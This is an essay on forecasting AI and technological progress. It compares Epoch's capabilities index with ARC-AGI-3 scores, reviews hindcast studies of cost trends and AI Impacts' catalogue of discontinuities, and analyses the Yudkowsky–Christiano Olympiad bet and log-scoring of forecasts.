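Two measures of recent AI progress give very different impressions. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a capabilities index. The best score in August 2025 was 150, for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for that model in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so GPT-6 Astra was close to the trend.

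ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive games, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's reports. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in context during a long task.

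A combined index tends to be smoother than its parts because sudden gains on a few tests have a limited effect on the total. A steady index is therefore weak evidence that no single ability has jumped. In 2021, Yudkowsky similarly expected world economic output to stay smooth even if AI was about to change the world abruptly, because output adds up so many smaller things.

The ARC-AGI-3 jump also looks different on another scale. Percentages squeeze together differences near 0% and 100%, so statisticians often convert a score *s*, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

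log-odds = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

The three scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. They rise by about 4.5 in the roughly four months to July and 1.4 in the next six weeks. Both periods gain about one unit a month, so the line is steep but nearly straight.

It is also a trendline fitted after the fact to only three points. In March forecasters had only scores below 1%, which gave them almost no information about the slope. The harness matters even more on this scale. A score of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, so changing the harness moved Astra's score by 6.4 units, more than the best score under the standard harness had risen since March.

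### Which series should count?

Forecasters should be judged on the measure and test conditions they named in advance. Someone who said in March 2026 that Epoch's index would continue at its recent pace was right, despite the rise on ARC-AGI-3. The index's steady pace likewise does not excuse a wrong forecast that no model would pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3 that year. If the forecast did not mention a harness, the standard one is the fairer choice because it is the same for all companies' models.

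Many forecasts name no measure. The best substitute is then the one that best informs the decision the forecast was meant to help with. An employer who asked whether a model could take over a task needs to know how often the model completes the whole task. A government that asked whether AI was improving faster than before may learn more from a combined index, as long as it knows which tests the index includes.

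In March, however, nobody could have used Epoch's index to predict when a model would pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3, because it did not show what index score a model would need. The Go trend was more useful in this respect because programs and humans were graded on the same scale, so a forecaster could see roughly how many stones still separated them.

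## How often technological trends hold and how often they break

Extrapolating the old trend in Go gave nearly the right date, but one success is weak evidence about trends in general. A fairer test is to run hindcasts with the same rule on many technologies, as researchers have done for the costs of dozens of products. AI Impacts instead searched history for trends that broke.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

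In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. Each record covered 10 to 39 consecutive years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as one transistor.

One study tested six formulas that other researchers had proposed. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. The original law described the growing number of transistors on a chip. Under another formula, Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936, before the transistor was invented, so he cannot have chosen it to fit transistor prices.

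Nagy and colleagues tested every formula by making hindcasts from each year in a record. They scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so predicting twice the true cost counted as the same error as predicting half of it.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, for example, the team predicted that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error is therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

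Forecast accuracy depended much more on the technology than on which of the better formulas was used. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past costs well but made such large and inconsistent errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. The formula was flexible enough to fit accidents in the past data, which statisticians call overfitting. Someone who saw only a chart of the fitted curve would have had no warning of the later errors.

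Moore's and Wright's laws performed similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls in proportion to e^(−*at*) and total production grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), where *t* is time, then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −*a*/*g*, which is Wright's law. For example, if solar panels get 10% cheaper every year and total production doubles every three years, they get 27% cheaper with each doubling, and both laws fit the data perfectly.

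If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate of decline. The database contained too few such cases to decide between them, so a government could not rely on this hindcast to judge whether subsidising production would make a technology cheaper. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) ran a similar comparison and found that the two laws' predictions were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

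### The error of the simplest rule

Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve through all the earlier data and forecast from the curve. If the latest cost was well above the curve, they expected it to fall back towards it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead and assumed it would keep changing at its recent average rate. This method was more accurate on average, especially over short periods, and let them calculate how large the forecast errors should be.

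Let *y* be the logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a constant drift *μ* plus a random shock *n*, which has variance *s*²:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + *n*

This is a random walk with drift. To forecast *t* years ahead, the rule averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplies that estimate by *t*, and adds the result to the latest value. It can go wrong in two ways:

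- The estimated drift is off because the last *m* years contained shocks of their own. Averaging *m* independent shocks leaves a variance of *s*²/*m*. Multiplying the drift by *t* multiplies its variance by *t*², which gives *s*²*t*²/*m*.
- Another *t* shocks arrive during the forecast period. Their variances add up to *s*²*t*.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

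If *s* is 0.1 in base-10 logarithms, a typical shock changes the cost by about a quarter. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five yearly changes, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 20) = 0.3. The standard deviation is then about 0.55, so a typical forecast would be too high or too low by a factor of about 3.5 (10^0.55).

The next table gives the same figure for other cases, still with *s* = 0.1.

| Years ahead | Typical error factor with 5 yearly changes | Typical error factor with 16 yearly changes |
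|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.7 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from misjudging the drift, so a longer record helps a great deal.

A large error in cost can still be a small error in time. Transistors had yearly shocks of about the size in this example, but their cost fell by roughly 40% a year, so an error of a factor of 3.5 equals only about two and a half years of progress. Solar modules had smaller shocks, and the same ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But their cost fell by only about 10% a year, so that error equals eight years of progress. The error in a predicted date therefore depends on both the size of the shocks and the speed of the trend.

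### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, drawn mostly from an updated version of the same database. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes so that they could make as many forecasts as possible, 8,212 in all. The errors grew with time about as the formula predicted, up to the twenty-year limit they had set.

But the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce, which raises the factor of 3.5 to about 6. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks coming in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added this effect to the model and chose the strength that best matched the observed errors. The good match is therefore partly built in, although a single value had to work for all twenty forecast lengths. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave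 a much weaker effect, but those records were too short to show which estimate is right.

Using more history improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the longest history tried in the main test. A forecaster with no reason to think the pace has changed should therefore start with the whole record. For METR's time horizons, a forecaster following that default would have used the slower growth rate, measured since 2019.

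At long range, progress tended to be slightly slower than the rule predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such studies, describes a 2021 comparison covering six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than every method predicted. It also describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts up to 2018 fell inside their prediction interval. This is a mild success, because four years is a short period and a wide interval is likely to contain the results.

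The count of 8,212 forecasts overstates the strength of the evidence, because forecasts for the same product overlap and long records supply far more of them than short ones. Milk production in the United States, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 of the forecasts, or a third. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall results. But 39 of the 53 technologies belong to their chemical category, so the test provides more evidence about the prices of products such as polystyrene than about inventions that surprised the world.

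Farmer and Lafond also selected technologies in a way that favours the trend. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have made that selection. Commercial nuclear power and solar cells both came into use in the late 1950s. Solar modules have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results did not depend on which data they left out, but their rule still depends on the forecaster having a technology that will improve.

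They also used the method to make a real forecast. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and 33 years of changes gave a drift of −0.10 a year in natural logarithms. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

One forecast gave about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This estimate allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Without that allowance, the same data give a chance of about 1%.

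Farmer and Lafond's model is of little use for judging how likely sudden breakthroughs are, because it assumes that shocks follow a bell curve. They found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than a bell curve implies. For solar modules, ten extra years of progress in a single year would be a shock of nearly seven standard deviations, which the model treats as practically impossible. Yet other measures of technology have jumped by much more than ten years of progress.

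### Searching for breaks

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search over several years for sudden jumps in technological trends. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then looked for measures with usable data, leaving out those that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. The group had not started or had not finished examining about fifty of the suggestions.

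The researchers measured each jump as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years since the last record. They calculated the earlier rate from two points, without fitting a line to the data in between. Where they judged progress to be exponential, they did the same calculation with logarithms. They also judged by eye when a new, faster trend had begun.

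The search covered 38 trends in 21 areas (37 at the start of Grace's summary). Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that AI Impacts calls "robust", meaning that they clearly departed from an established trend. Five more produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 events produced jumps of at least ten years, but their trends were too short or irregular for the jumps to mean much.

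These are the ten large robust cases:

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
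| Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
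| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and says she has corrected many errors. She would not be surprised if the list gained or lost one or two events, but she would be surprised by a change of more than three. Nuño Sempere separately investigated ship size and the time needed to travel round the world. The project still depends heavily on its researchers' judgments of which trends were clear.

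### Columbus's second voyage

The first jump in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* is measured against a trend of only two points, an estimate of 2.72 knots for the year 999 and 3.29 knots for Columbus's first voyage in 1492. The page counts his 1493 crossing, at an average of 5.8 knots, as 1,465 years ahead of that trend.

Between those dates, speed grew by a factor of 1.21 in 494 years, or 0.0385% a year on a logarithmic scale. The second voyage was 1.76 times as fast as the first. At the old rate that would take

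ln(1.76) ÷ 0.000385 = about 1,470 years

Subtracting the single year between the voyages makes almost no difference, and rounding explains the small gap from the published figure.

The size of the jump depends mostly on a guess about the speed of one medieval crossing. If the speed in the year 999 had been 2 knots, the jump would fall to about 560 years, and at 3.1 knots it would rise to about 4,700. With the original speeds and linear progress, the jump is about 2,170 years.

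AI Impacts doubts that technology explains much of the faster second crossing. Crossing times vary with the weather, and the crew had learned from the first trip and now knew where they were going. AI Impacts does not consider the jump robust, but it counts the voyage three times among its 88 jumps of ten years or more, because the voyage also set records for carrying a message (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*) and for carrying a weapon. The number of separate events is therefore a better guide to how often trends break than the number of jumps.

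The non-stop flight of 1919 rests on much better data. Passenger liners competed for the record from 1841, when it stood at 11 knots, to 1909, when it reached 26.1. That is a gain of 0.221 knots a year. The aeroplane averaged 106 knots ten years later, so the jump was

(106 − 26.1) ÷ 0.221 − 10 = about 351 years

Adding a knot to the 1841 figure would change this only to about 377. The assumed shape of the trend matters more. If liner speeds had been growing exponentially, the jump would be about 100 years, barely enough to make the list. On the same assumption, the 1987 superconductor jump would shrink from 140 years to about 33. Both are clearly jumps under either assumption, but whether they exceed a century depends partly on the choice of curve.

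### Turning the counts into a rate

AI Impacts found at least one large robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. The trends averaged 0.001 such jumps per year each. Taken at face value, that is about a 1% chance in any decade that a given trend will jump ahead by more than a century's worth of progress.

These figures come from a search for cases that seemed abrupt, so they are not a plain base rate. AI Impacts therefore calls its result a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. An unbiased estimate would require choosing measures at random or by a rule that ignores how their graphs look, which Grace lists among the open questions.

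The search for jumps was far from perfectly efficient, though. Many promising suggestions turned out to involve smooth progress. Penicillin produced no jump of ten years or more in the trend for American syphilis deaths, partly because an earlier drug already worked. AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose 2012 success made neural networks popular, was only a few years ahead of its short trend. The team also found many jumps where it had not been looking for them, and Grace came to think jumps were more common than she had assumed.

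The yearly rate could also be too low for modern technology. Some trends span thousands of years with hardly any data, and including those years lowers the average. Nine of the ten large robust events happened after 1800, though better records may explain some of that concentration, because the researchers cannot confirm a break in a trend when they have so little data.

Even in this collection, large robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14% of the total progress in a trend. Someone extrapolating the trend would have predicted much of the rest but would have been badly wrong about the jumps, which are what people remember.

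### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The hindcasts and the search for breaks measured different things. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its record used the same unit throughout and had no missing years. Products that lasted long enough for someone to publish such a record may have improved unusually smoothly. Each record also covers only one technology, so it never shows a jump from one technology to its replacement.

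The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped when aeroplanes first made the trip non-stop, although liners had been getting gradually faster for decades and aeroplanes had also improved gradually. Aeroplanes could not cross without stopping until their range reached about 1,600 nautical miles, so sixteen years of improvement in their speed entered the record at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright Flyer could have crossed in 1903 at its top speed of 30 mph, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. A database that listed ships and aeroplanes separately would show two fairly smooth trends.

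Records for a single feature also jump more often than broader measures. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more in features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in its other measures. One rich or determined customer can order an enormous ship, such as the *Great Eastern*, but can't do much to change the average cost of polystyrene. The hindcasts are therefore more relevant to forecasting the cost of a product already in mass production, while the AI Impacts cases are more relevant to a record that one project could break or a task that several rival technologies might perform.

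### Jumps that people could have seen coming

Some jumps were predictable from a different trend. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, an unpowered missile has to be launched at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest previous crossing on AI Impacts' list was by an airliner at 288 knots, so the first missile with enough range had to break the record by an enormous margin. Grace points out that somebody who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have forecast this. This is a retrodiction and does not show that anybody did, but it rests on physics that engineers already knew.

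The Paris Gun may have surprised its targets for another reason, which is that armies had not wanted such a gun before. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record AI Impacts knew of was about a mile for an object shot from a gun and about ten miles for any object. Grace suggests that armies could have built one earlier but had no use for a gun that was inaccurate and fired small shells. Germany wanted to frighten Paris, so forecasting the jump would have required knowledge of German war plans more than of artillery.

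With superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, the surprise came a year before the jump. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found it near that limit in a ceramic, a kind of material in which hardly anyone expected it. The new record was only 26 years ahead of a slow and uneven trend, and AI Impacts did not judge it a robust jump. In 1987 a related ceramic worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero and made the list of ten, but physicists already knew by then that this family of materials could superconduct.

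## Testing forecasters in advance: the Mathematical Olympiad bet

Studies of past trends can show how often trends break, but not whether a particular person is good at predicting when one will. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought recent history supported his own view, but neither had many recorded forecasts to prove it. They looked for bets on which their predictions differed and found one, on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

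### Who failed to see it coming?

Yudkowsky had been reading an essay in which Christiano argued for gradual progress. He said it would convince the same sort of people who had trusted Hanson's arguments in 2008 and then failed to foresee AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Christiano replied that AlphaGo had not surprised him much and that GPT-3 was closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He accepted that nobody could check this afterwards. He argued that people who wanted to say that events had vindicated them had to say in advance what they expected to happen.

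Christiano also wanted bets as a check on himself. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he admitted that he constantly saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a research paper reporting a surprisingly large improvement, though he thought he saw more evidence against it. Each time, he had to guess what Yudkowsky's view would have predicted after he already knew what had happened. A bet would correct for his hindsight bias because Yudkowsky would have to give his own numerical prediction in advance.

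Yudkowsky held Christiano to the same standard, saying it was not enough to be unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for predicting it, and suggested that Christiano publish his forecasts for the next five years. Christiano answered that his forecasts all seemed boring to him, and that he would not know how to interpret the results without a second set of numbers to compare them with. If 2 out of 20 unlikely things happened, he would not know whether to take Yudkowsky more or less seriously.

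### The same lines until late

Yudkowsky explained the shortage of bets by saying that he and Christiano forecast the near future in the same way, by extending straight trendlines for as long as there are any to extend. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until AI abruptly became powerful enough to end the world, while Christiano expected smooth growth throughout. On that account, their forecasts would differ only near the end, too late for Yudkowsky to collect on a bet.

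Their failed attempts give him some support. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead within two. They discussed machine translation, self-driving cars and romantic chatbots without agreeing on terms. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the catastrophe had arrived.

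If the two views agree about the next five years, though, nothing that happens in those years can be evidence for either, as Christiano pointed out. The same reasoning applies to the years that had already passed. AlphaGo is evidence for Yudkowsky's view only if that view implied a higher probability for such events than Christiano's did. In that case, it should also imply a higher probability for similar events in future, and the two men could bet on those.

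Christiano proposed finding such bets by naming a number of measurable trends, each of which a believer in smooth progress should think more likely to continue than Yudkowsky did. In the comments on their exchange, Yudkowsky said that a smooth measure found in hindsight is little help to people who have to act beforehand. That is a reasonable doubt about how useful smooth trends are, but someone who says only that a trend may continue or may break has not given a probability, and so earns no credit for either outcome.

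Yudkowsky's charge also fits Hanson's admirers better than it fits Christiano, whom Yudkowsky later described as better informed than most of them. Yudkowsky's explanation of why he and Christiano found so few bets is plausible, but if he relies on it, he can't also count AlphaGo and GPT-3 as victories over Christiano.

### Gold by 2025

Yudkowsky and Christiano's one clear disagreement was about programs that prove theorems. Yudkowsky thought their methods looked primitive and that a little more effort might achieve a lot. He said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance.

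The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and each of the six problems is worth seven points. The score needed for gold changes from year to year.

Both men reached their final numbers quickly. A commenter mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%". Christiano answered with less than 4% for a gold by the end of 2025. He then went through ten years of problems and found that solving only four had earned gold more often than he remembered. He raised his figure to 8%, and put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem of the year, which is usually number six. If he had stayed at 4% for gold, he would have stood to lose twice as much.

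Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, shortly after OpenAI announced a program that had solved two Olympiad problems. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest reached gold under the contest's time limits at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Silver or bronze would not count, and Christiano thought those much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%. They staked credibility rather than money. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a figure above 16% if he wanted more credit for a win, and eventually treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

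Christiano also said how a gold would change his views. His probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden "hard takeoff" from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. He would also take a gold as a sign that he was generally overconfident in his forecasts.

Christiano acknowledged that the bet could test little. He had never worked on theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result would not show whether extrapolation works. Theorem proving had attracted little money, so the result would be weak evidence about his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He was also uneasy that his forecast was the more extreme one. The two had looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky would be taking a risk too, but they found no clear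 disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world.

A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest warned that the result would depend heavily on which problems came up. He thought a specialised program might score 35 out of 42 on the 2015 problems while being nowhere near able to solve problem six.

### Five problems out of six

OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes one of the company's researchers as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google announced the same score two days later. Both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which gave them 35 points each, exactly enough for gold. The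 Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

Christiano had written that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. He wrote this on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. The market's rules required one of the two men to acknowledge a success. Christiano did, and the market closed as "yes".

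Christiano's other forecasts did better. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. Yudkowsky had named no figure for it, so their forecasts on that problem can't be compared. Christiano had also said that an AI good enough for gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about what new things AI could do. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level he had given to only two other problems since 2000. AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five. In May, a Google model had solved one rated 30, and at the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40. Because no problem was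 rated between 25 and 50, the new models had no real chance to show that they could solve harder problems than earlier systems. Epoch AI does credit them with being more reliable, because they could submit only one answer to each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

Epoch's argument doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's win, because it compares July 2025 with the preceding months, whereas the bet compares it with early 2022, when two solved Olympiad problems were news. Somebody who followed the field closely should have made most of Christiano's promised update before July. But the argument does show how much the outcome of a single yes-or-no question depends on luck. If the Olympiad had included one more hard problem in place of an easy one, the same models might have won silver, and Christiano would have won the bet.

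### One bit

On the log score, the gold medal puts Yudkowsky ahead by

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

If there had been no gold by the end of 2025, Christiano would have been ahead by

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits

The payoffs are unequal because Christiano made the bolder claim. Both men expected a year without a gold, so that result could hardly distinguish between their forecasts.

Neither forecast was good. Yudkowsky's log score was −2.6 and Christiano's was −3.6, both worse than the −1 that a 50% forecast would have scored. One commenter on Christiano's post guessed 30% in 2022, by his own account on intuition alone, and scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky.

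Yudkowsky's lead of one bit over Christiano corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, and Christiano at first recommended that people weight the two men accordingly. A commenter called this adjustment far too strong and proposed raising Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% instead, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the recommendation to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, whereas people wanted to know whose view of AI was right.

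How many such bets would settle the matter? Suppose that events of this kind really happen 16% of the time. Yudkowsky then gains one bit on 16% of the questions and loses 0.13 bits on the rest, so his average gain per question is

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits

Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. At 0.05 bits per question, reaching those odds takes about 67 independent questions. Even then, if Yudkowsky's probabilities are right, there is a 14% chance that seven or fewer of the 67 events happen, which would put Christiano ahead.

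The number of independent questions needed for the average lead to reach 10 to 1 depends heavily on how far apart the forecasters are, as the next table shows.

| The two forecasts | If the higher one is right | If the lower one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 7% | about 610 | about 680 |
| 8% and 16% | 67 | 82 |
| 4% and 12% | 42 | 59 |
| 5% and 20% | 17 | 25 |
| 25% and 75% | 5 | 5 |

Christiano made similar calculations during the exchange. If he gave each of eight events a 4% chance, his opponent gave each 12%, and none happened, the evidence would favor him by a factor of two. Five events at 5% against 20% would favor him slightly more if none happened.

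The top row is the situation Yudkowsky described, in which the two views nearly agree about the next few years. A test would then need hundreds of questions, and few people have the patience for that. The bottom row is the situation one commenter hoped for when he asked Yudkowsky to name something that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not and Christiano didn't. Yudkowsky answered that he could hardly find anything he rated at 75% and Christiano at 25%, because the future isn't that easy to predict.

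### What a fair test needs

The forecasts have to be probabilities with dates. Yudkowsky offered a looser kind of record, a list of people who had made bold and correct predictions about AI. It included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had said he could take on Go and win. One commenter refused to call this a track record because nobody had fixed beforehand what would count as success. "Log score or it didn't happen," he wrote. Another commenter thought this standard was too strict. He said that under it, neither the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries nor his bad arguments for large doses of vitamin C would tell us anything about Pauling's judgment. The first commenter agreed that unscored statements are worth something and said bets are worth rather more. But a list of remembered successes has the same selection problem as the stories about Rutherford and Wilbur Wright.

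The rules for deciding the answer must also be fixed, because small differences in wording can reverse it. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered almost the same question about the same contest, but required that some people outside the company had been able to use the model. It closed as "no" on 29 July. Yudkowsky and Christiano had borrowed their question from a public challenge that required the program to be open-source, and Yudkowsky would have lost if they had kept that condition. He had noticed the problem in 2021 and specified that he was forecasting the technical capability, not anyone's willingness to publish it.

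As the table shows, the questions should be ones on which the forecasters disagree, preferably by a lot. This is difficult to arrange because a person who thinks the future is hard to predict tends to give middling probabilities to everything, leaving his opponent to make all the bold claims. Yudkowsky did suggest some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect that either, at least not until after AI had become dangerous.

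A test of forecasters should also score the forecasts of a simple trendline. Yudkowsky and Christiano both said that they extrapolate when they can, so either might beat the other without beating the trendline. The random-walk rule that Farmer and Lafond tested gives a range as well as a central forecast, so it can be used to calculate the probability that a price or a score will pass a certain level by a certain date. That probability can then be compared directly with a person's forecast using the log score. For the Olympiad, there was no trend to extrapolate, and the nearest substitute was the Metaculus forecast of 8%, the same as Christiano's.

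Finally, the test needs many events, and someone has to list them before knowing which will happen. Suppose one forecaster gives 8% and another gives 16% to each of 25 possible breakthroughs, and two of them arrive, exactly the rate the first forecaster expected. The second gains 2 bits on the two successes and loses 3 bits on the 23 failures, so the first leads by 1 bit, or 2 to 1. Counting only the breakthroughs that arrived would put the second forecaster ahead by 4 to 1. People easily forget expected breakthroughs that never came, and leaving them out always favours whoever gave the higher numbers.

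Counting the same failure many times has the opposite effect. Yudkowsky complained about sceptics who say every year that some advance won't come within five years. If it comes after twenty years, they will have been right about fifteen times and wrong about five, which looks like an excellent record, even though they may have said the same thing the year before it happened. Those twenty answers are closer to one forecast than to twenty. Questions about different achievements can overlap too, because one improvement in language models might produce gold medals in mathematics, programming and physics within a few months of each other. A set of 67 questions about AI could therefore contain far fewer than 67 independent tests.

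### How the 2021 statements have held up

After the Olympiad result, one commenter said he had lost track of what the original disagreement was about. Christiano had believed both that powerful AI was some way off and that it would arrive smoothly, and people tended to merge the two beliefs. A gold medal by 2025 counts mainly against the first. It came sooner than he expected, but according to Epoch, models from the preceding months were already close to gold-medal level, roughly as one would expect if progress were fast and smooth. His promise to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% after a gold therefore looks too generous in retrospect. He had assumed a gold would show that engineering effort mattered more than the steady improvement of general methods, but OpenAI said its model relied on general-purpose techniques.

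In 2025, another reader went back to part of the exchange and thought Christiano came out mildly ahead overall. Christiano had expected larger revenues and more investment before human-level AI, and steadier improvement in programming ability, and events seemed to be going that way. The reader gave the Olympiad bet to Yudkowsky and found the rest hard to judge because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions. This was a quick impression from someone who knew how things had turned out, so it is open to the same hindsight bias that the bets were meant to prevent.

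The reader also faulted Christiano's prediction about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI. In 2021 Christiano predicted that its shares would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI, because competitors would erode its profit margins. He had lost the same bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and his alternatives rose 50%, but said the loss only made him like the bet more. Yudkowsky offered no prediction of his own, so Christiano told him he could not claim afterwards that reality had proved him right.

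## The record of experts and forecasting panels

The Olympiad bet tested two people on a single question. Researchers have also taken much larger sets of technology forecasts, some from the 1960s, and counted how many came true. AI forecasts with numbers and dates are more recent, but many of those dates have now passed.

### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous books of professional futurism. It lists 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the century ended. Albright had eight experts grade these forecasts on a five-point scale in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). About 45% received an average grade of "okay" or better, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016).

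The experts gave high marks to the forecasts that businesses everywhere would use computers and that satellites would broadcast directly to people's homes. They gave the lowest marks to forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. This could mean they thought each innovation had a 65–90% chance, but Muehlhauser doubts it. The book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 83%, so the innovations on the main list should have been more likely than that.

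If they gave each innovation 90% and 45 of the 100 arrived, their average Brier score is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

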